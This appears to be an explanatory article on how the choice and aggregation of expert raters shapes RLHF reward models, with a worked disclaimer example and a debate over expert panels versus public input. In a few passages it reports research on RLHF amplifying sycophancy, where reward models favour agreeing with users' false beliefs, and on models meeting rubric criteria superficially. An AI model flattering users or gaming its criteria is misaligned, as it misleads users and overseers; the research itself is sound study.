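# How the choice of raters shapes reward models trained on small expert panels

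## How a reward model learns from a few raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to define in written rules. Most people can tell a tactful answer from a clumsy one, for example, but few could define tact precisely enough for a computer to check it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute the method's appeal to the fact that good behaviour is easier to recognise than to specify. Raters compare answers and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer, including those no rater has read. Developers use these scores to train the language model, which engineers call the policy in this setting.

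The raters on a project make up its panel, and panels are often small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data for an early Anthropic assistant. In medicine or law, a developer may have only a handful of qualified raters. Replacing one member of such a panel can change what the reward model learns, and the effect can grow much larger before it reaches a user.

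### From comparisons to scores

The InstructGPT project, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for much of the later work. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 in small steps towards answers that the reward model scored higher.

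A ranking breaks down into pairs. Someone who ranks nine answers has in effect made 36 comparisons, and the pair is the unit from which the reward model learns. The reward model itself, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, ties that number to people's choices:

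P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

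Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y⁺ for the answer that the rater chose and y⁻ for the one that the rater rejected, on prompt x. The training procedure then minimises this loss:

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is a sum over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.36 if the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 70%, and 1.20 if it gave that choice only 30%. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score until further changes no longer reduce the loss.

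It is easy to find where the pushing stops for a single pair that raters judge many times over. Let p be the share of judgments that favour A, and let d be the difference r(A) − r(B). The average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The slope reaches zero when σ(d) = p, which gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is the log-odds of p. The reward difference is therefore a restatement of the share of judgments on each side.

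The loss does not depend on who the rater is. Each row of data holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so shuffling the raters' names among the rows would not change the fitted model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Very different panels can therefore produce identical data. Answer A gets 50% of the choices when three raters waver evenly between A and B, and also when half of a panel firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of rater behind them. Identifying those types requires rankings of at least three answers.

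The standard loss for reward models has no terms for individual raters, but statisticians have versions of Bradley–Terry that do. One version, in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), multiplies the score difference by a number γ for the rater, which is high for consistent raters and low for noisy ones. The fitting procedure estimates γ along with the scores. This protects against carelessness but does less for honest disagreement, because all the raters still share one set of scores. An expert who carefully and persistently disagrees with the others will tend to get a low γ, just as a careless one does. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a mental-health dataset with labels from clinicians, instead uses rater-specific parameters to smooth the labels while keeping differences between clinicians that matter, such as who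 breaks a tie.

### Pooling, majority vote and averaging

Because the reward model gives each answer one score, training it on several people's judgments requires an aggregation rule, which combines those judgments into one signal. Training applies such a rule even if nobody chose it.

By default, the developer pools all the raters' comparisons into one dataset and fits the reward model with the loss above. When there are many answers, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, an old voting rule. Siththaranjan et al. and Halpern et al. both prove this for an idealised case with unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for every answer. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's average predicted chance of beating a random alternative equals its average observed chance. The predicted average rises with the score, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by how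 often a random rater prefers them to a random alternative.

The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers and doesn't account for how much is at stake for each rater. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on pooled feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but a minority loses information it needed to work out how to afford college.

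Under majority vote, several raters judge the same pair and the developer keeps only the winning side as the label, so a two-to-one split looks the same as unanimity. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this and treat the minority's labels as noise. They show that the combined procedure amounts to another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. Developers may also drop or down-weight the pairs on which raters disagree most, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes as part of the current routine. On a small panel, those may be the pairs on which the choice of members matters.

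Raters can grade each answer, for example from 1 to 5, and the reward model then learns to predict the average grade. This preserves the strength of people's views, which pooled comparisons lose. But suppose one rater scores everything a point lower than another while ranking the answers the same way (a level difference). If the two have graded different answers, the severe rater's batch will look worse than it is. Comparisons avoid this problem, and averaging is possible with them too. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) describes a scheme that trains a separate model for each rater and adds up the models' scores.

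Raters who label more comparisons also have more influence on the reward model. The pooled loss is a sum over comparisons, so a rater who supplied half of the comparisons contributes half of its terms, and the fastest or most available rater has the most influence. Lambert describes how the InstructGPT team dealt with the same problem among prompts. A prompt with nine ranked answers would have outweighed one with four, so the team divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Dividing each rater's part of the loss by the number of labels they gave would make the same correction for raters.

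### One panel, one disclaimer

Suppose three experts compare pairs of answers from a mental-health chatbot. The answers in each pair are alike except that one includes an explicit "I am an AI" disclaimer. Experts A and B each prefer the answer with the disclaimer 30% of the time, expert C prefers it 90% of the time, and all three label the same number of pairs. The pooled rate is (30 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 50%. The log-odds of 50% is 0, so the reward model learns to score answers the same with or without the disclaimer, even though each expert has a preference.

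If someone with C's views replaces B, the pooled rate rises to (30 + 90 + 90) / 3 = 70%, and the learned difference becomes log(0.7 / 0.3) = +0.85 in favour of the disclaimer. If someone with A's views replaces C instead, the rate falls to 30% and the difference to −0.85. Replacing one rater can therefore turn a neutral reward model into one that favours or penalises disclaimers, even when no rater changes their mind.

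The aggregation rule also affects what the reward model learns. The table gives the learned difference for each panel under the three rules. The majority-vote values hold if all three experts judge every pair and decide independently. For averaging, the developer fits one model per expert and takes the mean of the models' scores.

| Panel | Pooling | Majority vote | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | −0.13 | +0.17 |
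| A, C and a second C | +0.85 | +1.85 | +1.18 |
| A, B and a second A | −0.85 | −1.29 | −0.85 |

With the original panel, the rule for combining ratings determines whether the result favours the disclaimer. Majority vote goes slightly against it because A and B together can outvote C. Averaging the score differences favours it because C's 90% corresponds to +2.20, which outweighs the other two raters' −0.85 each. Replacing a rater also has a larger effect under majority vote. On the panel with two Cs, the disclaimer wins 86% of the votes, compared with a pooled rate of 70%.

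An uneven workload can have a similar effect. If the original three experts stay but C labels twice as many pairs as either colleague, the pooled rate moves to 60% and the difference to +0.41.

### How optimisation magnifies the difference

A difference of 0.85 sounds mild, since it stands for a preference of 70 to 30. The policy need not reproduce that preference, however. Standard training raises the expected reward and charges the policy a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

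maximise (expected reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. (Some authors, Halpern among them, use β for the inverse of this number.) The problem has an exact solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as the start of their analysis. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). For two answers this becomes

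odds after training = odds before × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With β = 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tried, and a starting policy that includes the disclaimer half the time, the difference of 0.85 becomes odds of exp(8.47), or about 4,800 to 1. A panel that liked the disclaimer 70% of the time therefore produces a policy that omits it about once in 4,800 answers. The panel with the second A produces a policy that includes it about once in 4,800. A small β in effect raises the panel's odds to a high power, in this case the tenth power of 7/3.

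Policy training also amplifies the smaller differences in reward. C's double workload leads to odds of 58 to 1 in favor of the disclaimer. With the original panel and equal workloads, the trained policy would use the disclaimer in 22% of answers under majority vote, 50% under pooling and 84% under averaging. Training amplifies random error too. If evenly split raters give 100 labels, the learned difference has a standard error of 0.2, and training turns an error of that size into odds of about 7 to 1.

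The policy matches the panel only in a special case. Xiao and colleagues show that the raters' proportions carry over when β equals 1 and the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer. With no penalty, a preference of 51% to 49% would make the policy give the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues also propose a different penalty, which rewards variety in the answers and in theory makes the policy reproduce the raters' proportions. In tests on two small models, it cut the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%. Whoever sets up the training therefore partly decides whether the policy magnifies the majority's preference, and under the usual setup it does.

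Other techniques can also amplify a modest preference. Developers sometimes run the training again from the tuned model, so that the penalty applies only to movement since the last round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same theoretical solution as a single round with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1, each of which would reproduce a 70% preference if run alone, would together produce odds of about 4,800 to 1. Another technique, best-of-N sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, however small its lead. If answers with the disclaimer score even slightly higher and half of all drafts contain it, the best of 16 drafts will lack it only when all 16 do, which happens once in 65,536 times.

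Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the mechanism on a different trait, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt they took 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Under best-of-N sampling, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the reward difference predicts the direction in which behaviour moves, but it does not establish the size of the effect in a deployed model.

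### What the example assumes

The disclaimer example varies only one feature. Real answers also differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, so a disclaimer contributes only part of the total score, and an answer without one can still score higher for other reasons. If the answers with disclaimers are also longer or more cautious, the reward model may learn to reward disclaimers when the raters actually preferred the length or caution.

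The example also assumes that the reward model fits the panel's rate exactly. Developers often limit the scores with regularisation, which penalises large values or stops the fitting early. For instance, a penalty on squared scores with weight 0.1 shrinks the difference from 0.85 to 0.69. The final odds then fall from 4,800:1 to just under 1,000:1, but a user would see almost no change.

A third assumption is full optimisation, meaning that training reaches the ideal policy. In practice, training stops sooner, and the starting odds are seldom even. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a model before this stage of training and found that it gave one answer far more probability than the other in nearly every pair. An uneven start can weaken the effect, but at β = 0.1 it has to be very uneven. A policy that initially used the disclaimer in 1% of its answers would still end up using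 it in 98%.

These simplifications mostly make the example too strong, but it can also understate what real reward models do. The formula implies a score difference near zero wherever raters split evenly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared reward models on pairs that divided the raters and on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice. The score differences were about as large on the contested pairs, even for models trained on every rater's label rather than only the majority's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concluded that superficial features of answers often influence reward models more than they influence the human labels, so a slight imbalance in the training data can become a strong preference in the model. A reward model trained on a divided panel may well score one answer far above the other.

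### Experts who write rubrics

Experts now also shape rewards without comparing answers. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model acting as an AI judge checks each answer against it. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes rubric scoring as a popular alternative to a single general preference, partly because several separate signals are harder for a policy to exploit than one. AI judges also save expert time, since a rubric written in an afternoon can be used to score millions of answers, while experts who compare answers must spend time on every label.

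This changes how an individual expert's view enters the reward. Suppose that C writes the chatbot's rubric and awards a point to any answer that identifies its author as an AI. The answer gets that point regardless of how many experts favour the disclaimer, and the data contain no labels from A and B to offset it. If A had written the rubric, it might have left out this criterion or deducted a point for the disclaimer. When several experts draft a rubric together, their discussion determines how their views are combined, and the finished list may not show that anyone disagreed. The score also depends on how the AI judge interprets each criterion, such as whether it counts a passing mention of "this chatbot". The policy optimises against the resulting score as it would against any other reward.

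### Whose judgments the panel stands for

The arithmetic cannot show which of the three panels in the example was the right one, because that depends on the constituency, the people whose judgments the model is meant to follow. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for stating whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

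Whether a change of panel is an error depends on whose judgments the panel was supposed to represent. If it was supposed to represent only A, B and C, perhaps because a hospital chose them for their judgment, then the pooled rate of 50% is their verdict, and replacing one of them means consulting a different authority. If they are a sample from a larger group, the rate is an estimate and may be a poor one. In a profession where one clinician in five thinks like C and the rest think like A, the true rate is 42%, but a panel of three drawn from those two camps can only produce rates of 30, 50, 70 or 90%. And if the two camps want different things for reasons that each could defend, a reward difference of zero describes neither of them.

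## The case for following the expert panel

One argument for having a model follow a small expert panel is that society already handles skilled work this way. A few qualified people, rather than the public, decide drug doses and how much steel a bridge needs, and they are accountable for the results. On this view, a mental-health chatbot should behave as good clinicians think it should, so its developer should train it on the judgments of some good clinicians.

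Supporters of following the expert panel argue that experts notice errors and harms that users miss, and that they judge carefully, so a few of their labels can be more useful than many careless ones. They also argue that a named panel can be held accountable for its decisions, unlike an anonymous crowd, and that professional standards bind experts even when the public would prefer something else.

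People who argue for following the expert panel often conflate three claims: that experts know more facts, that they weigh values better, and that they have the authority to decide. A pharmacist knows which drugs interact and most patients don't, but that knowledge does not make the pharmacist a better judge of how much risk a patient should accept for less pain. Even a pharmacist who judges such trade-offs wisely may have no right to settle them for someone else. Most of the published evidence is about whether experts know more facts.

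### What lay raters miss

An emotional-support chatbot can comfort a user, suggest another way of seeing the situation, or agree with the user's version of it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing. Endorsing worries them most, because agreeing that a friend acted out of spite, for example, may strengthen the belief causing the distress.

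To find out whether ordinary people notice endorsement, the researchers took 30 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Then 94 American adults each read one post with its three answers, marked which behaviours were present and rated how helpful each answer was. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the 90 answers.

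Both experts marked the same endorsing behaviour in 30 instances. A majority of lay raters caught 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). They caught 67% of the reframing and 86% of the soothing. They rarely saw endorsement where both experts had marked none, so their main error was overlooking it.

On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the friend persona's answers averaged 2.87 and the therapist persona's averaged 2.78. Yet across the nearly 9,000 answers in the wider study, the friend persona endorsed more and reframed less. A reward model trained on those helpfulness ratings would score the two styles about the same, so policy training would do little to favour the therapist's.

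The result is limited as evidence for expertise. The two experts agreed well on soothing (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on endorsement (0.40). The 60% figure counts only the instances that both experts marked, so it leaves out every case on which they disagreed. It also comes from people who had a form listing what to look for, which ordinary users don't have. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they note that it can be the right response to someone who has suffered a real injustice. The experts were better at detecting a behaviour, which supports the claim about facts. The study did not test anyone's answer to the question of values, which is how much a chatbot should side with a user who may have been wronged.

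The case for expert raters may also get stronger as models improve. Gehrmann notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve these models further. He also cites work suggesting that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect.

### OpenAI's physician panel

Laboratories have used expert panels most extensively in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test released in 2025, uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. The physicians came from 60 countries and had 26 types of medical training, according to *TheraAgent* (2026). Their rubrics list what a good answer should include or avoid. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

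HealthBench's panel had 262 physicians, but there are about 19 conversations for each of them, so probably no more than a few worked on any one rubric. HealthBench has 34 consensus criteria that apply across many conversations, but they make up a small part of the whole. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, drew on 41,180 of its criteria, and 85% of those each applied to only one conversation. One physician's views can therefore still determine what counts as a good answer to a particular question.

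A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own physician-developed rubric. Because the experts and the users belong to the same profession, following the panel conflicts much less with following the audience.

### Training on a few careful judgments

Several teams have tested how much can be done with a small amount of expert time when rubrics supply the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the asset manager Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked that an AI judge applying them agreed with expert labels it had not seen.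 They then combined the judge's scores with an automatic measure of search quality and used the resulting reward to train the model on 79,000 questions. This improved search results by up to 6% over simpler pass-or-fail rewards. Some of that gain probably came from having finer-grained scores of any kind, since a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from when all its attempts fail.

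Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. They work at Surge AI, which supplies expert training data. Its experts wrote office tasks such as scheduling and business writing, with 10 to 40 criteria for each. After training on about 900 of these tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters met 73.4% of the criteria on new tasks, up from 57.9%. That nearly matched a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. The small model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two instruction-following tests written by other teams. However, the figures come from a single training run, and the team did not train a second model on the same tasks with machine-written criteria, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts and how much from having detailed criteria.

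Mehta and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics to argue that the experts mattered. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers where people had already chosen the better one. The judges used either their own rubrics or ones that human annotators had written from the question alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better answer 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with the human ones, a gap of 27.1 points. Across seven judges, the gap ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points.

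One question in the set reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric gives credit for requesting the missing interest rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. More model-written criteria do not help much. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics of its own than with four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per question, against 58.0% with its own full rubric. This is good evidence that a few careful criteria can work better than many poor ones.

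The study by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence for following a professional panel. They measured how well judges pick between two answers and did not train a model on the rubrics. They chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap on ordinary questions may be smaller. Their nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students with experience in evaluating language models. They were skilled at writing criteria, but we can infer little from the result about the judgment of doctors or lawyers.

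The differences between models trained on different rubrics were much smaller. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 7,034 medical questions from public chatbot data to train a 4-billion-parameter model that had scored 40.6% on HealthBench before training. The two papers' scores are not comparable because the models and test questions differ.

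| Study | Source of the rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | A model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Physicians | 34.8% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues | A model that saw which answer physicians preferred | 46.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues | The same drafts after physicians revised them | 51.0% |
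| Lyu and colleagues | A model working from 119 principles agreed with physicians | 51.1% |

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, physicians' rubrics beat unaided machine-written ones by 2.8 points. When a model could see a good reference answer, its rubrics worked as well as the physicians'. Expert knowledge seems to have helped, but a reference answer could supply it as easily as a list of criteria.

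Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when physicians revise rubrics drafted by a model. The revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole and 1.7 on its hardest questions, but the unrevised drafts did better on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, by 85.3% to 81.7%. The drafting model had already been told which answer most physicians preferred, so the comparison understates the physicians' overall contribution. Reviewing all 7,034 rubrics took them 632 hours and cost $15,173, or only about two dollars per question.

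HealthBench scores are biased toward following the expert panel because the physicians' rubrics define the test, so a higher score means that a model has moved closer to that panel's standard. Higher scores show that models can learn a panel's standard from a modest amount of data, but they cannot show that it is the right standard to learn.

The advantage of having people write the rubrics may not last. In March, *RubricRAG* (2026) reported that models writing rubrics without examples missed much of the clinical detail in human ones. By October, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, had a method that needs no human labels. It keeps criteria that stronger models meet more often than weaker ones, and its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best earlier method's did. The researchers still call expert rubrics the gold standard and judge their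 method largely by how well it agrees with them.

### Who gave the experts the right to decide

Following an expert panel can make someone accountable for a reward model's standards, which accuracy alone does not. If a named clinician approved the rule that a chatbot must state its limits, a patients' group can ask her for her reasons, a colleague can dispute them and the developer can replace her. None of this is possible when the rule comes from thousands of anonymous clicks. The developer has to record who decided what, because standard reward-model training does not. Rubrics make this easier because a criterion can be labelled with its author's name. Lyu and colleagues describe their 111 physicians by specialty and seniority, so a patient can learn what kind of doctor shaped the model but not whom to question.

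Professional standards provide a stronger argument for following the expert panel than accountability does. A doctor should refuse antibiotics to a patient with a cold, however much the patient wants them, and a lawyer should refuse to fabricate evidence for a client. Such standards exist because what a client wants is sometimes a bad guide to what the professional should do. A reward model trained on clients' preferences would erode these standards, and a defender of the expert panel would say this happens when developers train health chatbots on users' ratings.

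Licences, courts, disciplinary boards and the patient's right to go elsewhere make these standards binding. A doctor's licence lets her treat her own patients under those rules, but it does not authorise her to decide how a chatbot should speak to millions of people she will never meet. A panel has some authority when it applies a standard that its profession has already adopted, such as a published guideline on suicide risk. It has much less when the profession has no rule, which may well be the case for AI disclaimers in therapy-like conversations. Experiments on accuracy cannot give a panel that missing authority. Gehrmann wants raters with enough expertise, and also holds that reward data should reflect the preferences of the model's intended audience. A developer can do both for a tool that only clinicians use, but the two aims can conflict for a public chatbot.

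Evidence that experts weigh values better is also thin. Lyu and colleagues collected new preferences from three physicians on every pair of answers and compared them with the original users' choices. The physicians agreed with the users on only 60% to 64% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in knowledge, because a user may not notice that a fluent answer recommends a dangerous dose. Some may come from differences in priorities, such as how much reassurance to offer or how readily to send someone to hospital. Researchers could separate these causes by explaining the relevant medical facts to lay raters and checking whether their choices moved towards the physicians'. Any disagreement that remained would be about values, and the test would not show whose values were better.

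### Another panel, another answer

The main objection to following the experts is that another equally qualified panel could decide differently. Lyu and colleagues' physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. On nearly half the pairs, replacing one member of the majority with someone who shared the dissenter's view would have reversed the label. These figures imply that two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs on average. Physicians agreed with one another more often than with users, but only by six to ten percentage points.

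Larger panels reduce the problem slowly. Suppose that 60% of a profession prefers answer A. A majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will still prefer answer B 35% of the time, and with a panel of nine this falls only to 27%. Some of the disagreement may be careless error that discussion would remove, but psychiatrists and physicians also disagree in ordinary practice, and careful experts can hold lasting differences of principle.

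A developer can publish its rules for choosing panel members, such as a licence, ten years of practice and a quota for each specialty. Outsiders can then check whether it picked people who would give it convenient answers. But each rule also affects the panel's verdict. If therapists from one tradition value openness about being an AI more than those from another, the quota for each tradition will largely decide whether the chatbot uses disclaimers. Requiring ten years' practice excludes recently trained clinicians, and requiring a licence excludes former patients. HealthBench drew its experts from 60 countries, but *ClinConsensus* points out that its rubrics are in English and do not cover guidelines specific to China. Whoever picks the panel still decides which differences between experts it should represent, and two panels that meet the same rules can still disagree.

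The developer can also have the panel write down its standard, as with HealthBench's consensus criteria and Lyu and colleagues' 119 principles. Members can then leave without changing the reward, and critics can challenge the written standard directly. However, the standard can contain value judgments that look like technical advice. For example, under one of the 119 principles, the model should convey possible danger in "calm, non-alarmist language". This is a judgment about how to balance frightening people against failing to warn them, and another panel might balance them differently.

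Someone also has to apply the written criteria, and model judges do so imperfectly. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared how GPT-4.1 and physicians applied HealthBench's consensus criteria, and the model scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Even with human rubrics, the judges in Zhang and colleagues' tests reached only about 85% accuracy. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked something the rubric required but chose it anyway because it rated the explanation highly.

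Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubrics* that fixed criteria also become less useful once a model has learned to meet most of them, because they no longer separate good answers from better ones and the model may start to satisfy them superficially. They used a second model to write new criteria throughout training, and this outperformed fixed rubrics. In the main version, prewritten rubrics still anchor the new criteria. A version without that anchor also improved the model, but no expert has approved the standard it learns. Whoever picks the panel therefore still chooses the judge, sets the weights on the criteria and decides when to revise them.

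Deliberating to a consensus can correct a factual mistake or bring up a consideration that one member missed, which a vote cannot do. Existing projects use a limited form of deliberation. In Lyu and colleagues' procedure, one physician reviewed each draft rubric, a second checked the changes, and the rubric passed only when both agreed. They agreed in the first round for 75% of the rubrics and within three rounds for all of them. But a majority vote had already settled which answer was better. The physicians had split on nearly half the questions, and for those they were agreeing on criteria for a verdict that some of their colleagues had opposed.

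Other teams, such as Surge AI, have a senior reviewer decide when the experts disagree. For *RubricBench*, two annotators wrote separate rubrics, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping the shared criteria and removing those that seemed subjective. The choice of senior reviewer may matter more than the choice of everyone else. The organiser also decides what the panel discusses, how long it talks and what happens if it cannot agree.

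Suppose the three experts from the disclaimer example argue for a week and still disagree, so their consensus rubric doesn't mention disclaimers. Answers with and without a disclaimer then receive the same score, as they did when the developer pooled the original panel's votes. Training therefore leaves the chatbot's existing use of disclaimers roughly unchanged, which means the people who chose its earlier training data have decided whether it adds them.

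## The case for following a wider public

Clinicians who rate a mental-health chatbot's answers help decide how it will speak to people who had no part in choosing those clinicians. Supporters of following a wider public consider this the main fault of expert panels. They see a panel as only a sample of that public or a proxy for it, and think its ratings matter only to the extent that they match what the public would want.

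### Who has a claim to be heard

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) apply it to reward models. Ideally, they argue, a developer would consult the whole "stakeholder population", meaning everyone an AI system will affect. Since it usually can't, it should pick a smaller group, for example by lottery (sortition), whose feedback leads to about the same result. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

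The stakeholders include people who never use the system. In one test prompt that OpenAI wrote for a public consultation, an imaginary manager wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. As the user, the manager might give a high rating to an answer that explains how. That answer would harm the women who apply for the job, but they cannot rate it or switch to another chatbot. A reward model trained only on users' ratings would not account for the harm to these women.

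The argument that people affected by a decision should have a vote on it is much stronger for questions of value than for technical ones. Patients do not vote on drug doses, but a dose depends mostly on facts, and a patient who dislikes it can refuse the drug. How readily a chatbot should send people to hospital also depends on how much weight to give their safety and their independence, and the developer's default applies to everyone who uses it.

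Conitzer and colleagues also expect practical benefits. A varied group is less likely to miss something important, and people may accept a system more readily if they had a say in it. But consulting more people does not settle how to combine their answers. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
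| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, picks C. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C for having the fewest first places and then picks A. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here because most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. It drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B. Each option can win on the same votes, so a developer that promises to follow the public still has to choose an aggregation rule and defend it.

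### A fair procedure

Another argument for consulting the public applies even if the experts have excellent moral judgment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people disagree about value, and that evidence and reasoning alone are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Even if a panel discovered the true moral theory, it could not reliably convince everyone else. A developer that built the theory into AI would impose one group's values on the rest, which Gabriel warns could become a form of domination. He calls the problem "political not metaphysical" because the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

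Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people already endorse for their own different reasons, such as human rights. The most widely supported rights, like protection from violence, mainly forbid things, so they would give a chatbot little guidance on most questions. Another way is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects they would want safety, probably some human control, and perhaps special concern for the worst off. But this is a thought experiment, so someone has to work out its result on everyone's behalf.

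People can also discuss the principles and vote on them. Gabriel argues that this can give the principles a legitimacy that good reasons alone do not provide, because people have endorsed them. He adds that systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need such endorsement, while less powerful ones may not. By that standard, the case for public input is stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for a tool that a few radiologists use.

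A fair vote can still produce a bad result. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. People can also want things that harm themselves or others, and those who have had little may have learned not to ask for more. He therefore favours some objective limits on what AI may do. However, the experts on a panel live in the same society as everyone else and may share its mistakes, so widespread moral error is not a strong reason to prefer them.

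### The discretion of raters

No set of instructions covers every answer, so raters have to use some discretion. Anthropic largely let its early crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters with judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Courts have procedures to review and correct a judge's decisions, but a rater usually picks an answer without giving a reason, and training can spread that choice across millions of conversations.

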